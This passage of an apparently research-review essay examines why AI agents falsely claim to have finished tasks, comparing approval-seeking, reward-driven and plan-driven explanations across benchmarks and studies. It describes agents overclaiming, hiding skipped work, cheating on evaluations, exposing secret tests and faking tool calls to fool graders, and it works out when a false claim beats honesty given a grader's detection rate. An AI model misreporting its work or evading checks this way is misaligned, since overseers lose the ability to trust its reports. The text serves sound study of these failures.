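The condition about evidence needs separate treatment here, although the paper uses one name for both failures. An agent that tells every reader it opened 40 files, whether it opened 25 or 40, is ignoring the evidence, but the reader has no effect on its report. That pattern would point to completion bias or plan commitment rather than approval-seeking.

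A test that varies the reader should keep the instructions the same. "Your reader dislikes blanket assurances" is close to an instruction to be precise, so an agent might follow it even if it doesn't seek approval. A cleaner test would give the agent the same request for both readers, including that it report the number of files read, and vary only what each reader would like to hear. One reader might be hoping to ship the program tonight, and the other might be looking for a reason to delay.

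A more demanding test also uses the user who wants a delay. This user would be pleased to learn that 15 files remain unread. If the agent has read all 40, approval-seeking predicts that it will sometimes claim to have read fewer. Neither a habit of claiming completion nor a plan to read everything would produce that error. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a similar check for a simulated stock trader that may have used inside information. Falsely denying such a trade protects the trader's gains, while falsely admitting to one gains it nothing. A model that is merely inaccurate could err in either direction, so a tendency to err in the profitable direction is more informative than a single false statement.

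Readers also differ in how easily they can catch a false claim. An agent might overclaim less to an expert because the expert prefers exact reports, or because the expert would probably open the log. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary one factor while holding the other fixed. Another test is to tell the agent that nobody will read its report. A drop in overclaiming would support the approval-seeking explanation, but no change would be only weak evidence against it, because a model trained on messages to people may keep writing as though someone were reading.

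### Experiments that change the audience

A direct test would vary only the reader of an agent's report on its own work, then check whether the report is true. Each experiment below includes some of that design, but none includes all of it.

Shkolnikov varied what the reader already knew. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played the role of a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. Each model then had to answer whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version the manager knew only what was in the report, and in the other she had already learned about the tip. The financial consequences were neutral. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured a concealing answer before it answered, to avoid mistaking a chance choice of words for a preference.

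Keeping Amy uninformed raised the preference for concealment by an average of 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions, the increase was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 and 1. A follow-up on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

Still, a habit that ignored the reader could not have produced the difference. The experiment shows that a model can adjust a false answer to its audience, which approval-seeking requires. It does not show that the model wanted to please Amy, because the experiment varied whether she could be fooled. The models were also playing a character with misconduct to hide, which is quite different from describing an unfinished review.

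In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied what the user hoped to hear. Their benchmark contains 477 versions of tasks from AppWorld, the simulated apps that Advani's study also used. Each version applies some pressure but leaves an honest response available, and has a counterpart without the pressure. In the sycophancy tasks, the user favours a conclusion that the agent can check. For example, one user likes a particular Spotify playlist and expects it to hold enough downloaded, non-repeating music for a half-hour walk offline. Starting a song doesn't show whether the playlist has enough such music, so an honest agent may have to disappoint the user.

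In the benchmark's sample prompt for sycophancy, the agent risks more than disappointing the user. Validating the user's expectation is a separately scored objective, and a reply that contradicts or even qualifies that expectation gets no credit and "permanently retires this assistant instance". An agent that gives in could be trying to please the user, raise its score or avoid retirement. Zhang and colleagues report the results for each type of pressure as raw counts and caution that these do not establish which type causes more deception.

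Across all six types of pressure in their tests, the judge model found deception in 24.8% of the runs it could decide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, where nobody pressed it for good news. This model evidently can overclaim without strong pressure to please, and such pressure didn't make it deceive in these tests. That counts somewhat against approval-seeking as an explanation, at least if approval-seeking means that more pressure produces more false reports. But the OverclaimBench reviews are much more tedious than most app tasks, and a model may easily recognize a threat of permanent retirement as a test.

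In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt informally reports that agents responded differently to an AI reviewer than to a human user. When the reviewer confronted them with something they hadn't done, they often made excuses, calling it future work or a documented limitation, or saying there was no time although no deadline existed. They were much more responsive when a user even hinted that something should be done. This fits an agent that cares more about a person's approval than a program's, but it equally fits one that has correctly learned to put the user's wishes above a reviewer's. Yang and colleagues note that a report is often the only account of the work that a later agent receives. The comparison could therefore be extended to reports by telling the agent whether a person or another agent will take over.

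*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) is the study that most directly varied human review. Xinya Du ran it after posts on X accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning work. The initial version gave Claude Code the same tasks under three descriptions. The first gave only the task, the second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also said that no human would review the output. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) covers a larger version with 855 sessions. It added a fourth description, which said that the code would become training data but that a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name.

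Du measured both the quality of the work and the effort behind it. In one benchmark, the agent had to write faster code for graphics processors, and a session passed only if the code compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and ran faster than the original. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten sessions passed under every description. Sessions with the "no human review" description ran 25% longer and took 22% more turns, while those with the staff engineer were slightly shorter, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate was 25% lower without review, but the gap was smaller and inconclusive in the larger rerun. In the other benchmark, the agent had to repair a planted bug in a training script and succeeded in all 162 sessions.

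Zafar points out that the agent's statements did not affect its score. It would not have lost points for falsely claiming "all tests pass" or gained any for honestly reporting a failure. We therefore can't tell from the results whether agents report more truthfully when they expect a human reviewer. Du suggests that the agent may have spent the extra time checking, but does not settle on a mechanism.

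Someone could still check the final messages from those sessions against the logs and count the false claims under each description, starting with the roughly one in ten graphics tasks that failed. The repair sessions would be less useful because the agent fixed the bug every time and so had no failed repair to hide, though it could still have claimed checks it never ran. To isolate the effect of review, the comparison should use descriptions that all mention training data and differ only in who, if anyone, will look at the code. Even then, naming a careful engineer as the reviewer changes both how much the agent might want to impress and how likely it is to get caught.

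## How rewarding finished-looking work could produce overclaims

An agent could also learn to overclaim without considering its readers, if the grader in training scored false claims of completion higher than honest accounts of unfinished work. The grader can be a program or another model, so this doesn't require a person who wants good news.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose the agent has opened 25 of the 40 files and is about to write its final report. If it claims to have read all 40, it earns 1 point when the grader accepts the claim and loses c points when the grader catches it. An honest partial report earns a points. If the grader catches false claims with probability q, a false claim earns on average

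(1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q(1 + c).

This is more than a whenever

q < (1 − a) / (1 + c).

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest report earns a = 0.3 points, an undetected false claim earns 1, and a detected one loses c = 1. Honesty then scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than 0.7 / 2 = 35% of false claims. If it catches a quarter of them, false claims average 0.5 points, which is more than honesty earns. If it catches half, they average zero.

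Developers can lower the threshold by punishing false claims more heavily or by giving more credit for honest partial reports. Raising the penalty to 4 points lowers the threshold to 0.14, and raising the credit to 0.6 lowers it to 0.2. If the grader gives no credit for partial work and no penalty for a false claim, the threshold is 1, so overclaiming scores higher on average unless the grader catches every false claim. If the grader can't see the transcript and never catches a false claim, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

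Training makes attempts that score above average more likely. If q is below the threshold, a model that sometimes makes false claims by chance will therefore gradually make more of them, without having to work any of this out.

The agent could also earn its point honestly by reading the other 15 files. Suppose this costs e points on average, because long attempts lose points or because something may go wrong along the way. Finishing then earns 1 − e, and the false claim beats it when

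q(1 + c) < e.

With c = 1 and q = 0.1, finishing is the better choice only if the effort it takes is equivalent to losing less than 0.2 points. That may be true of 15 short files but not of several days' work. Smyth and colleagues make the same point qualitatively, saying that finishing takes more effort as tasks become harder or more tedious, but claiming to have finished still takes little.

A reply to Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research restates an older version of this argument. Training can only select between strategies that the grader can tell apart, and on hard-to-check tasks the grader can't tell success from the appearance of success. The argument depends on the appearance being easier to produce, because training would favour neither strategy if both always earned the same reward.

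### Scoring that rewards guessing

A similar incentive affects how models answer factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, including SWE-bench, in which models write software patches that must pass a set of tests.

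Their proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. This is the inequality above with a = 0 and c = t/(1 − t), where q is now the chance that the answer is wrong. The threshold works out as

1 / (1 + t/(1 − t)) = 1 − t.

For t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only when the chance of being wrong is below 10%.

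A model that guesses lacks the information to tell whether its answer is right, but an agent that overclaims after opening 25 files usually has the evidence against its claim in its input. For the guessing model, q is the chance that the answer is wrong, while for the agent it is the chance that the grader detects the false claim. Giving a model more knowledge should therefore reduce guessing, but reducing overclaims requires a grader with access to more evidence. The benchmark survey covers public tests, which may differ from the private graders developers use in training.

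There is less direct evidence about those private graders. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. This explanation carries some weight because OpenAI can see its own training process, but OpenAI arrived at it after the fact. Another of the replies to Redwood Research describes a small experiment with a game called Word Chain, in which a model has to link words so that each pair appears in a common phrase, and a reward model scores the result. The models learned to insist that their phrases were very common even when they weren't. So training can teach a model to make false assurances about its own work, at least in a toy setting designed to allow it.

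### One score for the whole attempt

To see whether training could reinforce a false claim even if the grader ignores the final report, suppose a model attempts the 40-file review four times and the grader counts only the real flaws it finds. Two attempts find three flaws each, and two find one each. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the better attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1.

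Suppose one of the better attempts opened only 25 files and ended with "I reviewed all 40 files". The false sentence gets the same +1 as the search, so the model becomes more likely to write it again, even though it didn't help find the flaws. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which steps earned the reward.

Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that a single score doesn't inherently favour overclaiming, because training also strengthens honest sentences in good attempts and weakens false ones in bad attempts. Over many attempts, these effects should roughly cancel out unless claims of completion tend to appear in attempts that score well.

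Claims of complete work could be associated with higher scores for two reasons. The grader might read the report after all and be impressed by it. Or most of the claims might be true, because agents that really read all 40 files would find more flaws, score higher and end with "I reviewed all 40 files". Training would then reinforce that sentence because it came with better reviews, and the model might start to use it after incomplete reviews as well, without ever having fooled a grader.

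Smyth and colleagues also note that developers choose separately what evidence the grader sees and how finely it assigns credit. A grader can read the whole transcript and still give one score for all of it. Seeing the transcript makes the grader more likely to catch a false claim. Scoring each step separately keeps a false sentence from sharing the credit for a good search only if the grader checks that sentence against the tool calls.

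### Why training might reward stopping early

Part of the penalty for finishing a task may come from how developers set up training. Suppose an agent has 40 files to read, and a length penalty deducts 0.01 points for each file it opens. Reading the last 15 files then lowers its score by 0.15 points. If the grader catches 5% of false claims and deducts 1 point for each one it catches, a false claim lowers the score by only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points on average. The agent scores higher if it stops at 25 files and claims to have read them all.

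A context limit can have the same effect. If an attempt scores zero when it runs out of room before the final report, carrying on with a 20% chance of running out lowers the expected score by about 0.2 points. An agent trained under such a limit could learn to wrap up early.

Agents that learn to stop early under a limit could also keep doing so when the limit no longer applies. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short interactions led agents to stop too soon even when they had room to continue, and others in which agents left much of their tool-call allowance unused. This habit might explain why agents stopped early in OverclaimBench's security audit, where the files took up only a small part of the context window.

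Greenblatt's observations for Redwood Research are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop near the end of its window of 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suggests that possible causes are a length penalty, the risk of getting cut off, or training software that handled shortened transcripts badly. Opus 4.6 usually had plenty of room left when it stopped, so running out of space can't be the whole explanation.

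Pressure to stop early doesn't explain why the agent then misreports where it stopped. Admitting that 15 files remain unread takes one more sentence, which barely increases a length penalty. The pressure produces false claims only if the grader also gives honest partial reports a lower score. If a were close to 1, the agent could stop at file 25, say so, and lose very little reward.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking

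In April 2026, Greenblatt described a broader pattern that includes false claims of completion. On difficult projects, the agents he used would do some of the work, skip the rest, and write a report that gave a good impression. The reports often listed at length what the agent had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and played down or omitted the gaps. The agents were most likely to skip tricky parts where it wasn't immediately obvious whether they had succeeded.

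In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits for something. The agent wrote a sensible plan and added new versions of most functions, but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the codebase, it said it hadn't.

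He tried several remedies. Telling the agent to be thorough and not stop early often had no effect. He then set up the software so that the agent could stop only after writing a fixed sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. This helped, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was plainly untrue. That is close to what one would expect if training had rewarded finished-looking work, because writing the sentence now ended the job. The agent could equally have been treating the sentence as a formality.

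In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes this apparent-success-seeking mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, especially how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He suspects this behavior comes from a mix of drives and rules of thumb that happened to score well, along with something like motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think the agents are following a deliberate plan to deceive.

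His detailed observations can't establish the cause, because he had no access to the training process and didn't vary the reward. He says he is guessing and "doing some psychologizing". Most of his evidence comes from two Claude models and from unusually demanding work. He also changed what he was working on around the time he switched from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which makes the two models hard to compare. In many of his examples, he can't tell whether the agent was misbehaving or just not good enough at the task.

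Greenblatt also thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, though he was less sure about overselling than about early stopping. According to one reply, Opus 4.7, released days later, was already better at completing whole tasks. OverclaimBench tested even newer models on different tasks, and all of them misled in most of their incomplete runs. So the problem Greenblatt saw wasn't limited to two models, though this doesn't confirm his explanation.

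### Cheating on the hardest tasks

If harder tasks take more effort to finish, agents should take more shortcuts on them. The best evidence for this comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how they behave. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to do so. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks.

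The problem was severe enough to disrupt one of METR's main measurements. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

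| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

Every attempt METR had on several of the longest tasks involved cheating, so discarding those attempts left it with no data for those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

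Some of the apparent concentration of cheating on hard tasks may arise because honest successes are rarer there. The *Progress Report* describes cheating as a share of apparently successful runs on long tasks, and that share rises as honest successes fall, even if the agent cheats no more often. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 10 of every 100 attempts, however hard the task, and succeeds honestly in 80 on easy tasks but only 5 on hard ones. Cheating then accounts for 11% of apparent successes on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones. The missing data for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that cheating is concentrated on hard tasks, because METR discarded those attempts whether or not they would otherwise have succeeded.

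An agent can also cheat without overclaiming. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug or uses a forbidden method to improve its score, but the model could still describe what it did accurately. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Its results therefore support the general idea that agents pursue the score when the real task is hard, but they are weaker evidence about what agents write in their final reports.

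### What the model may have learned

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could go wrong. One is *specification gaming*, in which the agent satisfies the grader without doing what the developer wanted, as when a grader gives full marks to a false report. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere. This can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work before reporting it, "finish the work" and "appear to have finished" would have earned the same rewards. The model could have learned either goal, and nobody would know which until it faced a longer task.

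Both accounts describe how the training failed, but they don't identify what is now happening inside the model. There are at least three possibilities.

The model may simply have a habit of writing reports that look finished, which would lead it to make false claims but not to try to back them up.

If the model instead has the goal of appearing finished, it should find other ways to appear so. It might avoid tests that could fail, or find a new purpose for an experiment that didn't work. Greenblatt's agents were reluctant to test whether their programs worked from start to finish, and when a reviewer pointed out that an experiment was not what Greenblatt had asked for, they sometimes kept it and called it a control.

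The third possibility is reward-seeking, in which the agent bases its report on what it thinks the grader will check. If it learned that the grader compares reports with the log, it would read the remaining files, admit the gap, or try to fake the log. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen expects fitness-seekers, a broader category that includes reward-seekers, to adapt quickly to new rewards, since they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns a reward. A habit should change more slowly. This difference makes it useful to test a model by changing its beliefs about its grader.

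Some agents seem to take the grader into account. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a hacking evaluation. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A habit of writing cheerful reports can't explain this behavior. But a hacking test may encourage agents to think about the grader far more than a file review does.

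Other evidence is more consistent with habit. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it analysed in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, but often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. This doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief it never writes down. In other runs, models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. This supports the reward explanation in general but doesn't favour any of these three versions.

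The replies to Greenblatt's essay disagree on the same point. One commenter, who works at an AI company, argues that current models follow simple learned rules that lead them to misrepresent their work, and that they don't model the training process or deceive strategically. Another thinks Greenblatt understates the problem, and that agents are trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. A third, who runs a security company, says that much of its work is convincing agents that it can check everything they do. If that really improves the agents' work, it is evidence against a pure habit, because it suggests that agents respond to the chance of getting caught. However, the commenter doesn't compare them with agents that weren't treated this way.

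The same commenter describes agents that can't find a real security flaw and instead report a non-issue, such as a missing login on a service that was never meant to require one. This makes more sense if the agent has learned that a finished security review contains findings than if it is trying to give the customer good news.

### Easy tasks and other causes

The reward account has some difficulty explaining results on easy tasks. Finishing these tasks takes little effort, so an agent should gain nothing by pretending to have finished. Yet among Advani's failed AppWorld runs, false claims of success were more common on the easiest tasks than on the hardest. These figures are shares of failed runs, so they don't necessarily contradict METR's results, but they suggest that some agents aren't weighing effort against the risk of detection. An agent that stops after a brief look at an easy task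 and writes "success" may be acting out of habit, or may believe it has finished.

More reasoning does not reliably prevent overclaims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it acts, yet it had the highest rate of false success, 79%, in the customer-service tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Its reasoning often contained arguments that the task was complete instead of checks on whether it was. Rewarding finished-looking work could teach a model to reason this way, but ordinary overconfidence could also explain it.

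Lack of ability could explain some of the pattern on hard tasks. Mallen points out that models may do poor work in hard-to-check areas because they never received useful feedback there, even if they are trying their best. One reply to Greenblatt similarly distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. Lack of ability is a good explanation for bad work and for reports that repeat an error the agent hasn't noticed, but not for cases where the agent admits the gap as soon as someone asks.

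Another reply to Redwood Research suggests that the agent's situation causes the problem. The commenter says Claude misbehaves mostly after setbacks, when it seems to become demoralised, see the task as impossible and try to salvage whatever credit it can. The commenter also reports that simple encouragement worked surprisingly well, such as treating small steps as progress and failed tests as useful information. Training could still have created this response to setbacks, so the two explanations are compatible. But encouragement might also reduce false claims just by helping the agent finish more of the work. An experiment could isolate the effect on reporting by adding encouragement only after the work has stopped, just before the agent writes its final report.

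## How an earlier plan could shape the final report

A plan could cause an overclaim even if the agent doesn't care about its reader's approval and training never rewarded a false claim. In the 40-file example, the agent may base its report on the plan's line "read all 40 files" instead of the record of which files it opened.

### Sticking to a plan and reporting a plan

An agent can keep following a plan despite new evidence against it. It can also drop the plan and then describe its work as if it had carried the plan out. Both are forms of commitment to a plan, but only the second makes the report false.

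Suppose an agent plans to speed up a program by storing results for reuse, and its first test shows no improvement. If the agent persists, it will store results for more and more functions. This wastes time, but the agent can still report accurately what it did. If its report follows the plan rather than the work it did, the agent might give up after one function and write that the whole program now reuses stored results.

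In the 40-file review, an agent that persisted with its plan would open the last 15 files, so its claim to have read all 40 would be true. The overclaim occurs when an agent stops following the plan but still reports having completed it. Evidence that models persist with failing plans is therefore only indirect evidence about overclaims, though both behaviors could come from giving too much weight to earlier text.

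### How earlier text affects what a model writes next

A language model writes one token at a time, using probabilities that depend on all the text in its input. If the final reports in the runs it learned from mostly matched the plans, the model is likely to write a report that matches its plan.

The input also contains the tool results, which should make the agent more likely to report 25 files. But the plan states its total in a few words, while the agent has to work out the true total from 25 scattered tool calls. Such counts may be easy to disrupt. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models updated a written counter at every step, and inserting blocks of extra text harmed the counter's accuracy far more than it harmed their handling of each step.

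In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's own earlier mistakes can cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, within 15 turns, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

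To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They graded each answer as an update to the previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong. The model became less accurate as they planted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

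Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. Or earlier turns may influence the models less because their input no longer includes the reasoning from those turns. For models that didn't reason, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

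This shows that a model's earlier text can damage its later work, but it doesn't show that an earlier plan can cause false statements about that earlier work. The text was a list of wrong answers, and the damage was new arithmetic errors. Reasoning protected against those errors, yet Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service tests. Either reasoning protects less well against false reports, or those reports had another cause.

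### Escalation of commitment in people

Psychologists have studied persistence with failing plans, called *escalation of commitment*, since the 1970s, when Barry Staw ran an experiment on business investments. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the design. Participants learned how an earlier investment had turned out, then decided how to invest more money. In some versions they had made the first investment themselves, and in others they had inherited it. People put the most money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves.

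Researchers have proposed several reasons for it. People may feel accountable for the original choice, want to avoid wasting what they have already spent, or think the project is nearly finished. The last reason fits overclaims poorly, because agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed about as often after very shallow reviews as after almost complete ones.

### Tests of escalation in language models

Barkett and colleagues ran four versions of the investment task on OpenAI's o4-mini. In the version closest to Staw's, the model either invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions or was told that a predecessor had done so. Five years later in the story, it had to split another $20 million between the same divisions. The table shows how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

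| Who made the first investment | How it turned out | Average further investment |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18 million |
| The model | Well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19 million |

The model moved most of the money away from failing divisions. It gave them slightly less when it had made the first investment itself, whereas Staw found that people gave more.

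In another version, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials where the division had done badly, the model never endorsed putting more money into it. When the division had done well, the model endorsed reinvestment in 5.6% of trials. Barkett and colleagues report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of cases overall, but 492 of those 520 endorsements were for *moving* money away from the division. Strangely, the model endorsed moving money away from a successful division 85.8% of the time and away from a failing one only 12.6% of the time.

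Escalation was much more common when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. These results need some caution because the published figures conflict. The average shares of money reported for the two groups imply an overall average of about 73%, but the paper gives 48.7%.

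The last version cast the model as an executive who had championed a division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials. There was no version without these pressures for comparison. The model also hadn't made any earlier decision in the conversation, and the stock options gave its character a selfish reason to invest. The result shows that a model will convincingly play an executive with a personal stake in a decision, but it is little evidence of whether a model sticks to its own earlier plans.

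Other tests suggest that escalation is not a strong general tendency in models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), most models differed from people in how firmly they stuck to a goal. All of these tests used older models making simple choices, so they can't rule out escalation in current agents, but they do show that the human findings don't carry over to models by default.

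### Does it matter whose decision it was?

A plan could affect a report simply because it is text in the model's input, or because the model gives special weight to a plan it treats as its own. Researchers can separate these possibilities by keeping the earlier decision the same and changing only whether they attribute it to the model or to someone else.

The investment task does this only roughly. When o4-mini had made the first investment, it was also told that senior management was watching it closely and that its job depended on good judgment. When a predecessor had made the investment, o4-mini was a new hire with no such pressure. The difference of about half a million dollars could come from who made the first investment or from the added pressure.

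In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model sticks to an earlier answer more when it can see that answer. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model, and then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

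Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. When it received advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed 39.2% of the answers it could see and 85.0% of those it could not. With no advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing its answer also made the model more confident in it, and markedly overconfident when it received no advice. The comparison doesn't vary who gave the answer, so it can't show whether authorship matters.

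In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one. The model departed from the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it wasn't just copying what it had apparently said. This is encouraging for honest reporting because it suggests that a model can reject a statement attributed to it when the statement is obviously wrong, although a claim to have read 40 files is harder to check at a glance.

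Models seem to give extra weight to text simply because they are told they wrote it. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with arguments against their answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session increased how often it changed its answer by an average of 7.1 percentage points across seven models. The models therefore don't simply defend their first answer.

The same method would work for overclaims. An experimenter could give an agent one transcript in which it had planned to read all 40 files, and another in which the same plan came from a colleague who had since left the project. If the agent overclaims less when the plan is the colleague's, the plan's authorship matters. If the rates are the same, the plan may be acting as ordinary text or having no effect, and the experimenter could tell which only by also testing a transcript without the plan.

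### How often agents depart from their plans

Plans can produce false reports only if agents often fail to carry them out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found that agents often do fail. They had three models write a plan and then carry out tasks such as browsing websites, fixing software and moving objects around a simulated house. Nothing forced the agents to follow their plans. A run counted as following its plan if the agent completed every scorable step in the stated order, no matter how many extra actions it took in between.

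Agents followed their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed longer plans much less often. In the simulated house, Gemma-4-26B followed 92% of its shortest plans, about half of those with four or five steps, and none with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable, because missing one step counts as a failure and a long plan has more steps to miss. An agent that completed each step 90% of the time would follow a three-step plan in 73% of runs and a ten-step plan in 35%. Longer plans are probably also more common on harder tasks.

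These agents evidently did not always act according to their plans. Oota and colleagues did not examine what the agents reported afterwards, so the results show how often a report that followed the plan would be wrong, but not how often agents write such reports.

Some agents may also announce plans they don't intend to follow. *When Agents Lie* had models play repeated games in which they first planned privately, then announced a move, then acted. When the models did something other than what they had announced, they had usually planned to do so. In the most deceptive conditions, this was true in more than 90% of cases. A mismatch between an agent's stated plan and the log therefore doesn't prove that the agent changed its plan. The agent's private reasoning, if available, may show whether the agent intended to follow the stated plan when it wrote it.

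### Comparing plans, logs and reports in real sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the most direct study of whether reports follow abandoned plans. It compares the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and final report in each of 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, which contain 355,942 tool calls in total.

They used a model to extract the planned steps and the report's claims. They then sorted every step, claim and tool call into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or subagents, and other. This turned each record into a sequence of action types.

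To compare two sequences, they used the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the largest number of items that appear in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If P is the plan and L is the log, the formula for how far the agent departed from its plan is

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where |P| is the number of steps in the plan. Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of it.

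The other main measure asks whether the report, R, looks more like the plan or the log:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Repair is positive if the report matches the plan better than the log, and negative if it matches the log better. The name comes from the idea that the report repairs the gap between what the agent planned and what it did.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and test it. It reads the file, changes it, reads it again and stops. It then reports that it read, changed and tested the file.

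- Plan: read, write, test
- Log: read, write, read
- Report: read, write, test

The plan and log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and the average divergence was 0.357. Reports did not generally look more like the plan than the log. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 38.7%.

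But repair rose with divergence, with a regression slope of b = 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.648 to 0.895). At that slope, a session with a divergence of 1/3 would have repair about 0.26 higher than a session that followed its plan. That is roughly one claim, because the typical report made four claims and each changes repair by up to 0.25. The rank correlation was ρ = 0.548, where 1 would mean that sessions with more divergence always had more repair. The median report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, while reports from the sessions with the most divergence were generally closer to the plan.

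Plan commitment predicts this, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data can't identify the cause. They suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that the agent may use its plan to structure its summary. They also note that their result doesn't show that reports are wrong about outcomes.

A truthful report can have positive repair. Suppose an agent plans to read a file and then change it, but changes it before reading it. If it reports "I read the file and changed it", both claims are true. The report completely matches the plan but only half matches the log's order, so repair is 1/2.

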